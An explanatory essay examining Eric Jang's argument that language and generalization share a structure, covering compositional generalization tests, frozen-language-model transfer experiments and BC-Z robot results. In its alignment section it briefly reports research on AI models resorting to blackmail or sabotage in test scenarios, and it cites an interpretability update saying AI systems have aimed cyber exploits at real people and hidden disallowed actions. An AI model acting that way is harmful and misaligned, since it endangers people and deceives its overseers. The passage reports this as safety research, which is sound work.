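# Eric Jang's "To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization"

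## What the essay argues and the essay it builds on

*To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization* is an essay on machine learning that the roboticist Eric Jang published on his website on 17 December 2021. Jang starts by asking how many homes you would have to collect data in to train a household robot to wash dishes in a kitchen it has never seen. This requires generalization, which means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. Jang argues that generalization has the same structure as human language, so a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text) could help a robot generalize, even in tasks that have nothing to do with words.

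Jang was then a research scientist on Google's robotics team. *Eric Jang on Robots Learning at Google and Generalization via Language* (2022), a podcast interview The Gradient released three weeks after the essay, describes him as studying whether "big data and small algorithms" could do for robotics what they had done for computer vision and translation. By January 2024 he was vice president of AI at the humanoid robot company 1X Technologies, according to the blog New Savanna (2024).

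Machine learning theory does have a measure of generalization. A model's loss is a number for how wrong its outputs are, and the generalization gap is its loss on test data minus its loss on training data. (Jang also mentions excess risk and describes both as this difference. Strictly, excess risk is how far a model's expected loss lies above the best achievable one.) The gap doesn't help the engineer much in predicting what data would teach the robot a skill that its training data does not contain. It can only be computed once there is a trained robot and a set of test kitchens, and the theory behind it usually assumes that the test kitchens come from the same pool as the training ones. And because the gap is only a difference, a robot that breaks plates in familiar and unfamiliar kitchens alike has a gap of about zero.

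Jang gives no number of homes in the essay. In a later post, *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (2026), he wrote that he had once believed home robots would need millions of hours of data from customers' homes, with people steering the robots remotely, but that he no longer did.

### "Just Ask for Generalization"

The question mattered to Jang because eight weeks earlier, in *Just Ask for Generalization* (23 October 2021), he had argued that it may be easier to get the behavior you want by generalizing to it than by optimizing for it directly. He started from the premises that large amounts of diverse data matter more to generalization than clever model design, and that a model therefore generalizes in proportion to how fast you can push diverse data into it. Supervised learning, where every training example comes with the right answer, is very good at absorbing diverse data quickly, and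 Jang calls deep networks trained this way "data sponges".

Reinforcement learning, in his view, is a poor sponge. The argument concerns policies, a policy being the function that maps what a robot or agent observes to what it does next. Imagine an oracle that knows the best action in every situation. You could query it, record its answers and train the policy on them by supervised learning. Imitation learning is the practical version of this, with demonstrated actions in place of the oracle's. Reinforcement learning is for the case where nobody can supply the right actions. The policy acts, receives rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts it by trial and error to obtain more. The quantity to increase is the expected total reward over an attempt of T steps,

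R(θ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable weights and the average runs over starting situations as well as over the policy's own actions.

To know which way to adjust θ, the algorithm has to estimate from noisy trials how good the current policy is and which actions were responsible for the reward. Jang notes that measuring a robot's success rate on a single task to within a couple of percent can take thousands of trials (about 2,400 for a margin of ±2 points at 95% confidence, if the true rate is 50%), and a general-purpose robot might face millions of tasks and scenes. Working out which actions were responsible takes more trials still. He estimates that the two together require roughly H(s₀) × H(a) times as many trials as supervised learning would need for an equally good adjustment, where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the starting situations s₀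 and the actions a are. The robot has to repeat these trials at every update.

Jang rightly calls the estimate "hand-wavy". A million equally likely situations have an entropy of only about 20 bits, so the formula, read literally, gives a much smaller penalty than he describes. The estimate still seems right in direction. He cites the OpenAI team that trained a system to play the video game Dota 2 and needed millions of examples in each update to reduce the noise to an acceptable level.

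Running reinforcement learning on recorded data would avoid the need for fresh trials. Jang objects that such methods use the network's own value estimates as training targets, and that this tends to make training unstable. His evidence is informal. He cites "folk knowledge" and the experience of colleagues who tried two such methods on large robotics problems and found them trickier to get working than copying the recorded actions.

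Jang proposes instead to train a model on many behaviors at once and then ask for the good one. You may want p(y | x, task = g\*), the probability of each output y given an input x and the task g\* that you care about, but have no good examples of g\*. So you collect examples of many related tasks, train one network by supervised learning to predict p(y | x, task) across all of them, and set the task to g\* at test time. Giving a model an extra input that selects its behavior, such as an instruction or a target score, is called conditioning. A task used only for testing is a held-out task, and a model that performs it without any training examples of it does so zero-shot. The method depends on the network learning enough about how tasks relate to behaviors to produce the right behavior for g\*.

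Jang's main example is the Decision Transformer, a 2021 method that replaces reinforcement learning with sequence prediction. It works like this:

- Collect trajectories, meaning records of what various policies observed and did, from good policies and bad ones.
- Label each moment in a trajectory with its return-to-go, the total reward that was still to come.
- Train a network by supervised learning to predict the action from the situation and that label, or p(a | s, R) in symbols.
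- At test time, put in a high value of R.

If some recorded attempts at clearing a table earned 2 points and others earned 9, the network learns what both kinds of attempt look like, and the user then asks for a 9. Training never singles out the best policy. The bad attempts also help the network learn how situations and actions go together. Jang cites a similar finding from the team behind AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Imitating all human players, with the player's skill as an extra input, worked better than imitating only expert play.

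Asking a network for a high return raises two difficulties. In a game of chance, some high returns come from bad bets that happened to pay off, and the network may reproduce those bets. And if no recorded attempt earned more than 9 points, asking for 12 requires the network to extrapolate, which supervised training doesn't guarantee it can do. The nearest thing to an answer in the October essay is D-REX, a method that adds noise to a mediocre policy's actions, assumes that more noise makes for worse results, and trains a second network to rank the resulting trajectories. The second network turns out to be able to judge trajectories that are better than any the policy produced. Jang says it "magically extrapolates", and no one could explain well why it does.

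A target score can only sort behavior from worse to better. Jang recommends natural language as the conditioning input because a description can sort behavior by anything an observer can put into words, such as the task, how much the policy explores, or even how "animal-like" it is. People can also combine clauses as they go, without first writing a formal grammar of everything a robot might accomplish. The labels also take fairly little effort to produce. *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, one of the robotics papers he relies on, paired arbitrary recorded behavior with descriptions written afterwards, so whatever the robot had done became a correct example of the behavior described.

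### What the December essay adds

A network that has learned from a thousand described tasks will succeed at some newly described tasks and fail at others, and the October essay offers no way to tell which. Jang opens the December essay with this gap, asking how much is "too much to ask for". According to his list of talks, he presented both essays in one seminar that December at Stitch Fix, an online clothing company, so he evidently thought of them as one line of work.

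His answer comes down to three claims, which can be put as follows:

Claim 1: Language and generalization share one structure.

Claim 2: Language models capture that structure better than hand-written grammars do.

Claim 3: It is possible to transfer the structure from a language model to systems in other domains.

To argue that language and generalization share a structure, Jang takes five kinds of compositional generalization (handling new combinations of parts that were learned separately) from research on language. He points out that the same five describe what a robot has to do when it stacks blocks, even though that task involves no language. He infers that these patterns are features of generalization in general, and that they are easiest to see in language.

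Jang prefers language models to grammars because words are vague. No one can write down a precise enough definition of "an image of a cat", he observes, so the best formal definition anyone has is a neural network trained on a great many human labels. He expects the same of richer concepts, including those people use to describe generalization itself. This is also why he says at the outset that he does not want to build linguistic rules into neural networks. Such built-in assumptions may be what he calls "data in disguise", helpful while data is scarce but a hindrance once data is plentiful and the model meets cases where the assumptions fail.

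The transfer claim is the one with engineering consequences. Jang used the term "bolt-on generalization" to mean reusing a trained language model inside a system for another domain so that the system generalizes better. He had two pieces of evidence, which he called "preliminary". One was an experiment with a frozen model (a trained model whose weights stay unchanged when someone reuses it). The other was BC-Z, his team's robot, whose policy took in each instruction as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a sentence, image or task inside a model.

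Jang presents the claims as a chain, but some could be true without the others. A language model might help a robot simply because text contains a lot of information about kitchens, even if there is no deep identity between language and generalization. A working robot is therefore weaker evidence for the thesis about structure than it seems. The identity could also hold even if every practical attempt at transfer failed. If all three claims are true, the dishwashing question still has no numerical answer, but the kind of data to count changes, since Jang hoped that more text could replace some of the kitchens.

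### Asking a model to be aligned

The October essay applies the same recipe to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Igor Mordatch, who reviewed a draft, had pointed out that alignment remained hard for large models and that many attempts at it relied on reinforcement learning, which Jang hoped to avoid. In response, Jang proposed learning p(y | x, alignment objective) over many objectives and then conditioning on the desired one. To get the data, you would run the model and label each output afterwards with whatever alignment it had displayed. He granted that "just asking the AI to be nice sounds flippant", but thought that such "borderline-naive ideas" deserved to be taken more seriously, given how well large models were generalizing. The proposal depends heavily on the labels. If the people or programs doing the labelling mistake a plausible output for a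 good one, a request for good behavior will return plausible behavior. The proposal also assumes that the meaning of a description like "honest" carries over from labelled situations to unlabelled ones.

Recent evidence on that last assumption is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional test scenarios. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declines a very similar temptation, but misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with added instructions about values, such as openness and respect for rules, and deleted those instructions before training. The responses now tended to include ethical reasoning, and the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the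 AI gives advice, matched the best result from direct training with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. The study did not test Jang's proposal, since nobody asked the finished model for one alignment description among many, but it bears on his premise because the training carried over to quite different situations when the examples gave reasons, and much less when they only showed the right action. The instructions that produced the better transcripts were also, in effect, a case of just asking. Kutasov and colleagues say that their tests cannot rule out harmful behavior elsewhere. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems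 and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. The team now says it needs interpretability partly to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

### How Jang later qualified "just ask"

Jang returned to the October idea in March 2023, after trying GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In *Can LLMs Critique and Iterate on Their Own Outputs?*, Jang (2023) asked GPT-4 for a poem that does not rhyme, and it produced one that did. When Jang asked whether the poem met the assignment, GPT-4 answered that it did not and wrote a better one, though some rhymes remained. GPT-3.5 and the version of Anthropic's Claude available then answered that their rhyming poems did not rhyme. On an altered version of the river-crossing puzzle, GPT-4 correctly identified its solution as wrong but then gave another wrong one. It did the same when multiplying two five-digit numbers.

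Jang concluded that many problems are easier to check than to solve, and that someone without the compute to "just ask" for a solution can perhaps settle for "just asking" for verification. He acknowledged that his evidence was a handful of anecdotes. His one control, confirming that GPT-4 kept its answers when multiplying numbers between 1 and 20, was also weak, because a model that rejects every large multiplication would pass it without detecting any errors.

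Jang (2026) makes the larger revision in *As Rocks May Think*, a February 2026 essay that looks back at how language models learned to reason. In October 2021 he considered prompt engineering, the search for wordings that get better results out of a model, a viable way to improve machine learning models. He now calls it a dead end, at least for reasoning, because prompts such as "let's think step by step" could only activate whatever reasoning ability had happened to form in training. GPT-4 and its predecessors had too little of that ability, so the bottleneck was learning to reason in the first place.

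Jang credits reinforcement learning with removing it. His example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers took a strong base model, had it attempt mathematics problems, coding tasks and logic puzzles, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format. They did not grade the intermediate steps, but the model still learned to reason soundly. Jang admits that he would not have expected this. Speaking as an outsider, he guesses that earlier attempts failed mainly because the base models were not good enough to produce coherent reasoning that the rewards could reinforce.

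That appears to conflict with the October essay's advice to avoid reinforcement learning, but less with the reasons for it. Jang had objected that trial and error is an inefficient way to absorb diverse data. In the DeepSeek recipe, supervised prediction of text has already absorbed the data, the base model is good enough that some of its attempts succeed, and a simple rule can check each answer. The resulting generalization was uneven. Training on a narrow set of checkable problems improved reasoning about other things, but R1-Zero got worse at writing and open-ended questions, and DeepSeek needed four more stages of training to make a broadly usable model. Jang still sees a use for asking models for what we want. In the same post, he suggests that telling a reasoning model to think over everything it has tried so far and then try something else is a new kind of solution to the old reinforcement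 learning problem of how an agent should explore.

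## Is the structure of language the structure of generalization?

Jang's argument that language and generalization share a structure starts from five properties that linguists and philosophers associate with compositional language. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) collected these properties and turned each into a test for neural networks. Jang paraphrases them and matches each to something a robot might face when stacking blocks.

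| Kind | What the learner has to do | Language example | Block-stacking counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Recombine known parts in new ways | After "Bob ate pizza" and "Alice ran home", understand "Bob ran home" | Build an arrangement that was not in training |
| Productivity | Handle longer cases than those in training | After books of up to 200,000 words, read a longer one | Stack more blocks than in training |
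| Substitutivity | Treat a part and its synonym alike | Take "Bob had Dominos at noon" as nearly the same as "Bob ate pizza for lunch" | Stack blocks of an unfamiliar color |
| Localism | Interpret each part regardless of its surroundings | Read "brown dog" the same way in every sentence (Jang's own example is (2+3)−4, where 2+3 is 5 whatever follows) | Ignore distant objects when stacking two nearby blocks |
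| Overgeneralization, in Jang's version | Handle exceptions to a rule | Say "broke", not "breaked" | Avoid stacking a cylinder as if it were a cube |

Jang credits the block-stacking examples to *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The survey's block-stacking passage covers only systematicity, productivity and substitutivity, so the other two examples seem to be his own.

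The overgeneralization row reverses the term's original meaning. For Hupkes and colleagues, as for researchers who study how children learn to talk, overgeneralization is a mistake, as when a child who has picked up the "-ed" rule says "goed" or "breaked". Hupkes and colleagues look for this mistake in neural networks because it is a sign that the network has learned the rule. Jang uses the term for the ability to avoid the mistake. The reversal may come from Kirk and colleagues, who describe overgeneralization as whether models notice exceptions or are robust to them.

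The difference matters because Jang's version requires something that generalization can't always provide. A learner can't infer from "lived", "laughed" and "loved" that the past tense of "break" is "broke", and has to have encountered the exception. The cylinder is an easier case, since a robot can see that it is round. A closer counterpart to the original test would be a robot that has practiced on thousands of cubes and a few cylinders, and still sets a cylinder down on its curved side.

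Localism raises a different problem, because natural language may not have it. Hupkes and colleagues call the localist view of natural language "highly controversial", because a phrase's meaning often depends on context. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Peter may know that one tautology is true but be unsure of another. Although the two are true in exactly the same circumstances, swapping them inside "Peter thinks that…" can turn a true sentence into a false one. Arithmetic doesn't have this problem, which is perhaps why Jang's example is a sum. Stacking blocks is more like arithmetic than English in this respect. Engineers can build localism into a model, at least for simple language. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) reports four of the five tests on a small fragment of English and omits localism because the models were local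 by construction.

The list may also fit blocks so well because Hupkes and colleagues defined their tests to apply to any task. They ran the tests on string editing.

### What the five tests found

The inputs in that task are commands such as "repeat A B C", for which the right answer is "A B C A B C". Commands can nest inside each other, and the researchers matched the length and depth of the inputs to those of English sentences. They trained three types of neural network from scratch on about 85,000 examples. The best overall was the transformer, the type behind today's language models, which got 92% of ordinary test examples right. It did as follows on the five tests:

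- **Systematicity:** The researchers removed four pairs of adjacent commands, such as "swap repeat", from the training data. The transformer got 72% of the examples containing those pairs right.
- **Productivity:** After training on inputs with up to eight commands, it got 50% right on inputs with nine or more.
- **Substitutivity:** They gave four commands made-up synonyms. Swapping in a synonym left the transformer's answer unchanged 98% of the time if both words were equally common in training, and 90% of the time if the synonym had appeared only in the simplest inputs. In that harder condition, though, the two answers matched in only 34% of the cases where at least one was wrong, so the high score came largely from getting both right.
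- **Localism:** They made the transformer solve each input from the inside out, one command at a time. The result matched its answer to the whole input only 54% of the time.
- **Overgeneralization:** They changed the meaning of four command pairs in a very small number of training examples. At its peak, the transformer applied the general rule to 88% of these exceptions, before gradually learning them. With five times as many exceptions it hardly overgeneralized, and with a tenth as many it never learned them.

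Hupkes and colleagues warn against using the scores to judge types of network, since they did not tune the networks and other settings might give different results. Still, it is awkward for Jang that one type of network did very well on one kind of generalization and poorly on another in the same task. Kirk and colleagues argue more broadly that generalization is a class of problems, and that improving it in some settings could harm it in others. Jang can answer that he never took generalization to be a single quantity, and that language has several parts too. But then he can't assume that a better language model generalizes better in every way, and he needs to say which kind of generalization improves.

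### From two-word commands to sentences

Jang next turns to "disentangled representations". Researchers in this area aim to make a model represent a thing's attributes separately, so that it can recombine them. A vision model trained on images of green grass and red apples should then be able to represent red grass.

A robot could take its instructions in the same way, with one input for the skill and one for the object. Suppose there are 9 skills and 20 objects, giving 180 possible commands. If you collect demonstrations for only 45 of them, with every skill and every object included, you can use the other 135 to test systematicity. At 100 demonstrations per command, you need 4,500 demonstrations instead of 18,000. Jang calls this kind of scheme, in which every sentence has two words, a toy grammar.

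Jang points out that words are also standalone concepts, and natural language has many more ways to combine them. Adding a destination, as in "put the cup next to the sponge", multiplies the 180 commands by the 19 remaining objects, giving 3,420. With "and", "or" and "not", you can pick out any of the 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty sets of object types. His example "pick up the leftmost object that is not a cup" goes further, because no fixed object input corresponds to it. The robot has to find the cups, exclude them and compare the positions of the remaining objects. People can also add vocabulary as they speak, as in "Blickets are red with spikes, pick up a blicket", which defines a new word and immediately uses it.

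A robot that can receive all these commands may still be unable to carry them out. The two-word grammar works best if each skill combines with each object in much the same way, but washing a knife is unlike washing a sponge. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, measured how much harder recombination gets when the parts interact. They trained small transformers (not language models) to find a series of moves that turns one grid of digits into another. Each move shifts or rotates several cells at once, so a later move can undo or hide the effect of an earlier one. The largest network solved 79.6% of ordinary held-out puzzles. It solved 55.3% of puzzles designed to include combinations of moves that largely cancel out, and only 15.8% of the longest ones. Limiting the interactions between moves returned performance to roughly the ordinary level.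 If robots are similar, recombining skills in a kitchen will be hard, because each action changes the conditions for the next.

### "Wash many dishes"

Jang himself points out that the five kinds can be hard to tell apart. For example, a robot that has learned to "stack many blocks" and "wash a dish" might be told to "wash many dishes". This could test systematicity, since the robot has to combine "many" with a skill it has only practiced without it. It could equally test productivity, since the robot has to keep repeating a task it has only done once at a time.

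Length can mean several things, which is part of the trouble. "Wash many dishes" has as many words as "wash a dish" but calls for longer behavior. Jang notes that you could measure productivity in language by the length of the input, the length of the output, the depth of nested clauses, or the number of characters in a story. He half-jokingly compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because the boundaries between categories blur as you look harder.

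Jang asks of the dishes, "Does it really matter?" For an engineer it probably does, because the two failures call for different data. A robot that washes one plate and stops has not connected "many" with washing. One that washes six plates and then fails when the drying rack gets crowded has made that connection but needs training on longer runs. You can also design tests that separate the two failures. Qi and colleagues found that their networks still did worse on harder puzzles when the solutions were no longer than those in training, so length can't have been the whole problem.

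Jang suggests that if even the categories of generalization have blurred edges, then, like "an image of a cat", they are better learned from data than written as rules. He proposes language models for this because people manage well enough with natural language despite its ambiguity.

This is a good argument against hard-coding the five kinds into a network, but a weaker one for abandoning them as tests, since a test only needs a boundary that is clear enough for the case at hand. It also makes his claim about shared structure harder to check. That claim looked testable because the list could be compared with what robots do. If the real structure is whatever a language model has learned, that comparison won't settle much, and the main evidence has to be whether language models help in other domains.

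### Is generalization language, or can language describe it?

Jang's thesis has a strong reading and a weak one. The strong reading is that generalization *is* language, and Jang does write that "Language is generalization is cognition." The weak reading is that language can describe most of the generalizations people care about, such as washing dishes in an unfamiliar kitchen. The weak reading seems right, and most of his engineering proposal depends on little more than that. The strong reading faces several objections.

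Animals and babies generalize without language. A dog that has learned to push open one gate will try the same thing on another. Jang could reply that what the dog has learned may be structured like language even though the dog has no words. But then "language" would include whatever structure lets the dog generalize, and the thesis would be close to a tautology.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who introduced the term systematicity in 1988, saw it as a feature of thought in general. In Fodor's well-known example, anyone who knows the rules for understanding "John loves Mary" must also understand "Mary loves John". According to *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), Fodor and colleagues regarded compositional language as the natural result of applying systematic rules to language. On this view,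 text reflects systematic thinking but is not its source, so the strong reading has the relation backwards. This may not matter to an engineer, because a plentiful record of systematic thought could still be useful training data. Some generalization outside language does not follow rules at all, according to the same review, and this is harder to reconcile with Jang's argument.

The most direct evidence against equating language with cognition comes from neuroscience. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in *Nature* in 2024 that language is primarily a tool for communication. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems. The brain's language areas are also largely inactive when healthy people do many such tasks. These findings don't show whether language helped people acquire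 the abilities, and they are compatible with the weak reading.

Jang supports the strong reading by appealing to linguistic relativity, which he describes as the view that people also use language to communicate with themselves when they think. The term usually refers instead to the idea that speakers of different languages think somewhat differently because of those languages. That could be true even if most thinking used no words, so it doesn't show that language and thought are identical.

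The best counterexample for robotics is probably one that Jang later described himself. In *Ultra Instinct* (2025), he discusses decisions that happen too fast for conscious thought, such as how hard to press when turning the page of a book. He cites estimates that human senses take in about 10⁹ bits per second, of which people consciously perceive about 10. By his reckoning, chatbots respond once or twice a second, whereas people decide where to put their hands and feet about ten times a second. A dishwashing robot needs such fast control when a wet plate starts to slip, and people rarely write down how they catch one. Jang could say that a grip that works on a new plate is still a case of substitutivity, and that language can select the skill while a faster controller carries it out. Both points seem fair, but the controller would then have to learn to generalize mostly from something other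 than text.

### Chomsky, Marcus and meaning as use

Jang ends the essay with questions and answers, where he agrees "at face value" with the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that humans have an innate capacity for language. He reasons that humans are born with some ability to generalize, so if generalization is equivalent to language, they are born with some linguistic ability. This argument assumes the equivalence, so it can't support it. The agreement is also odd, because many of Chomsky's critics propose a general ability to learn *instead of* an innate grammar. Jang's more useful point is that knowing a capacity is innate doesn't tell you how to program it. People may be born ready to dislike snakes, but an engineer who wanted a machine to do the same might still have to train it on examples.

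His other exchange is with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that neural networks need explicit symbolic machinery. Marcus wrote that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, was "a model of word usage, not a model of ideas". Jang accepts the description but thinks a model of usage is what you want, because in his view a word's meaning is nothing more than how people use it. He allows that concepts such as life and death probably mean something to most animals, but says that humans have no way to implement such meanings formally. He also concedes that some word associations that models learn about race, gender and class are harmful.

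In *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, Moore (2022) rejects any separation between how people use words and what the words mean, but argues that text leaves out much of that use, including physical experience and shared social situations. One of his examples is the question "Can you remove this block without causing the tower to fall?", asked while someone points at a block. He expected a model trained on text and still images to answer poorly. People learn what "fall" means partly by watching towers fall, and the written record contains only some of that experience. How much is missing is an empirical question. Moore agrees that enough data could in principle close the gap, but doubts that scaling up alone is a realistic way to close it.

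### How well language models recombine what they know

Jang's preference for language models over grammars also depends on how well the models generalize compositionally. They are much better at this than the small networks of 2019, but still uneven. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, note that models which can solve superhuman tasks remain unreliable at combining familiar steps to solve unfamiliar problems. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can also produce a very different output, which is a failure of substitutivity.

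Their own experiments mostly test productivity. They took an open language model with 30 billion parameters, trained it with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, the training inputs were at most 64,000 tokens (word fragments) long and the test inputs ran to millions. The model on its own often did best on the short tasks, but its improvement carried over poorly to the long ones.

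The researchers then trained the same model inside a program that stores the long input separately. The model writes code to cut the input into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of itself, and combines the answers. Performance on the long tasks then closely followed performance on the short ones. They attribute this to each copy getting only a small, familiar problem, even when the whole task is new. Some of what the system learned also carried over to other subjects. For example, practice at matching texts by writing style helped it match mathematics problems.

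This supports half of what Jang says about grammars. The language model makes the vague judgments that no one knows how to write as rules, such as what category a question belongs to. But ordinary code handles the repetition, working through the parts one at a time, much as Hupkes and colleagues forced their networks to do in the localism test. Zhang and colleagues worked only with text, but if the same holds for robots, the best way to "wash many dishes" may be a short program that repeats "wash a dish" until the sink is empty.

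## Can a language model lend generalization to other systems?

Jang's third claim is that a system that doesn't handle text can use what a language model has learned about generalization. In the system Jang sketches, a light encoder turns the input, such as a camera image, into tokens that each carry about as much meaning as a word. A large language model processes these tokens, and a light decoder turns the result into the output the task needs, such as the name of an object or a movement of an arm. Because the language model is an ordinary transformer, you can also give it an instruction or a useful fact as extra text tokens.

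Jang thinks language models have a much bigger role in robots than the more obvious one of user interface, where a person says "wash the dishes" and the robot carries out the matching behavior. In the bolt-on design, the language model would process the image of the sink even if nobody had said anything. Jang suggests that if this works, it might be possible to improve generalization "simply by scaling up language data" instead of collecting more data for each task. Only one of the two experiments he cites puts non-language data through a language model.

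### A frozen language model that classifies images

That experiment comes from Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*. (Igor Mordatch, one of the four researchers, also reviewed Jang's October essay.) They froze GPT-2's self-attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and its feedforward layers, which process each token separately. They trained only a new input layer, a new output layer, the numbers that mark each token's position, and some scaling parameters called layer norm. For small color photos, these made up about 0.086% of the model's 124 million parameters. Only frozen layers could pass information between tokens, so to compare two parts of a photo, the model relied on connections it had learned from text.

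They tried seven classification tasks and compared the frozen model with transformers trained from scratch and with a frozen transformer whose weights were random:

| Task | Frozen, trained on text | Trained from scratch | Frozen, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a string of 1,000 bits from a half-masked copy | 100% | 100% | 75.8% |
| Compare two 5-bit strings bit by bit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
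| Evaluate nested list operations (ListOps) | 38.4% | 38% | 34.3% |
| Recognize handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.0% | 99.1% | 91.7% |
| Sort small photos into ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 68.2% | 70.3% | 61.7% |
| The same in gray, one pixel per token (CIFAR-10 LRA) | 38.6% | 42% | 36.1% |
| Assign a protein to one of 1,195 folds | 12.7% | 9% | 9.3% |

Lu and colleagues concluded that the frozen model performed about as well as a fully trained one. Their headline CIFAR-10 figure of 72.1% came from a frozen model with 36 layers instead of 12. The comparison models were often smaller, because large transformers were hard to train on so little data.

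Two of the paper's controls make the result less exciting than Jang's phrase "wildly exciting" suggests. In one, the researchers gave a transformer random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as GPT-2's. It scored 37.4% on ListOps and 97.2% on MNIST, so most of GPT-2's advantage over ordinary random weights on those two tasks came from having weights of a suitable size. This didn't work on CIFAR-10, where the score fell to 56.5%. In the other control, they froze a transformer trained on images. It beat GPT-2 on both versions of CIFAR-10 but did worse on proteins. Lu and colleagues suggest this may be because proteins, like sentences, consist of discrete units with a kind of grammar.

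These tasks also probably don't measure what Jang meant by generalization. None of them tests systematicity or the other kinds of compositional generalization. The protein task holds out whole evolutionary groups, but in the others the test examples are mostly similar to the training examples. On the gray photos, the frozen model classified 38.5% of the training images and 38.6% of the test images correctly, so its generalization gap was about zero because it did poorly on both.

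### What survived the re-examination

Rothermel, Li and colleagues reran four of the seven tasks in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (July 2021), published five months before Jang's essay. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Lu and colleagues had used a single value, 0.001, for nearly everything. Rothermel and colleagues tried values from 0.000001 to 0.01, chose the best for each setup on separate validation data, and repeated each run three times. They found that 0.001 was just below the learning rate at which the performance of fully trained transformers collapses.

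They also fixed the ListOps data. The original code had cut inputs of up to 2,000 tokens down to 512 and dropped the closing brackets, which made the long problems impossible to solve. With these changes, the results were:

| Setup | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 LRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, trained on text | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
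| All weights trained, random start | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| All weights trained, start from text | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

A frozen language model did worse than full training on all four tasks, and by a wide margin on all but MNIST, so the claim that it can match full training is not supported. The results do support the claim that learning from text first is useful. Among frozen models, the one trained on text did better than the one with random weights on every task. Among models with every weight trained, starting from GPT-2 helped a lot on the gray photos and slightly on MNIST, and made no clear difference on the other two tasks.

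This result is still surprising, since GPT-2's training involved no pixels, but it supports a weaker design than the one Jang proposed. You can't just attach the text-trained weights as a finished module. They are a good starting point, but you have to adapt them with data from the new task. For the dishwashing robot, text might reduce the number of kitchens needed, but these experiments give no reason to think it could replace most of them. Jang's essay cites Lu and colleagues without mentioning the re-examination.

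### BC-Z and the "heavy lifting"

Jang's other evidence came from a real robot arm. In *BC-Z*, Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) trained one policy on 100 tasks, such as placing a bottle in a ceramic bowl, using 25,877 demonstrations that took 125 hours of robot time. People gave the demonstrations with virtual-reality controllers. In more than half of the demonstrations, the robot attempted the task itself and the person took over when it was about to fail.

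A frozen sentence encoder turned each command into an embedding of 512 numbers. A separate vision network processed the camera image, and the embedding scaled and shifted that network's internal signals, so the same image led to different movements under different commands. The language model never processed the image, so in this respect BC-Z is closer to the user interface that Jang wanted to go beyond than to his bolt-on design. But it does test whether the similarities a language model encodes between commands can help a robot with commands it has never received.

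The training tasks used two separate sets of objects, with 21 tasks for one set and 79 for the other. Most of the held-out tasks mixed the sets, which tested systematicity because the robot had never seen those objects together. With four or five distracting objects on the table, the robot succeeded in 32% of attempts across the held-out tasks when given the command in words, and in 4% when given videos of a person doing the task.

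The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 44% on 24 unseen tasks, but this leaves out every task on which the robot always failed. The 24 tasks seem to come from an easier setting with one distracting object, where the robot had any success on exactly 24 of the 28 tasks in the results table. The average over all 28 in that setting was 38%. These are still good results for tasks with no demonstrations.

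Jang wrote in the essay that the language model "is doing the heavy lifting of task-level generalization". In the paper, Jang and colleagues put the emphasis elsewhere, concluding that the part of the system that controls the arm limited performance on new tasks more than the embedding did. They infer this from results on 21 of the training tasks, where the policy succeeded 40% of the time with language and 42% with plain task labels, which carry no information about how tasks relate. The robot usually moved towards the right objects but failed in the last centimeter, for example by not closing the gripper or narrowly missing the bowl.

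These two statements are compatible if "task-level" is taken strictly. The sentence encoder connected new commands to the old ones, which a label like "task 57" can't do for a task that has no label. But most of the robot's ability seems to have come from pooling robot data across tasks. On "place the bottle in the ceramic bowl", a policy trained only on that task's 1,000 demonstrations succeeded 5% of the time. Training on all 100 tasks with plain labels raised this to 45%. Using language instead of labels raised it to 52%, a gain not much larger than the measurement error.

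It is also unclear how much of a language model the robot needed. Jang and colleagues note that their commands had a simple verb-and-noun structure, which is close to the toy grammar Jang dismisses in the essay. A robot given separate inputs for the skill and the objects might have generalized just as well to new combinations. The paper mainly compares language commands with plain labels and human videos, and neither comparison answers this question.

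### Aligning videos to language

The videos provide somewhat better evidence for Jang's view. The team collected 18,726 videos of people doing the training tasks, and at first trained a video encoder to reproduce the robot's actions and to minimize a contrastive loss, which typically rewards an encoder for giving matching videos similar embeddings and other videos different ones. The embeddings fell into two main clusters, one for each set of objects. The encoder had apparently learned to recognize the objects on the table but not what the person was doing with them.

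To fix this, the researchers brought in a training goal based on language, which pulled each video's embedding towards the embedding of the matching command. In simplified form, the encoder minimized

imitation error + (1 − z_video · z_text),

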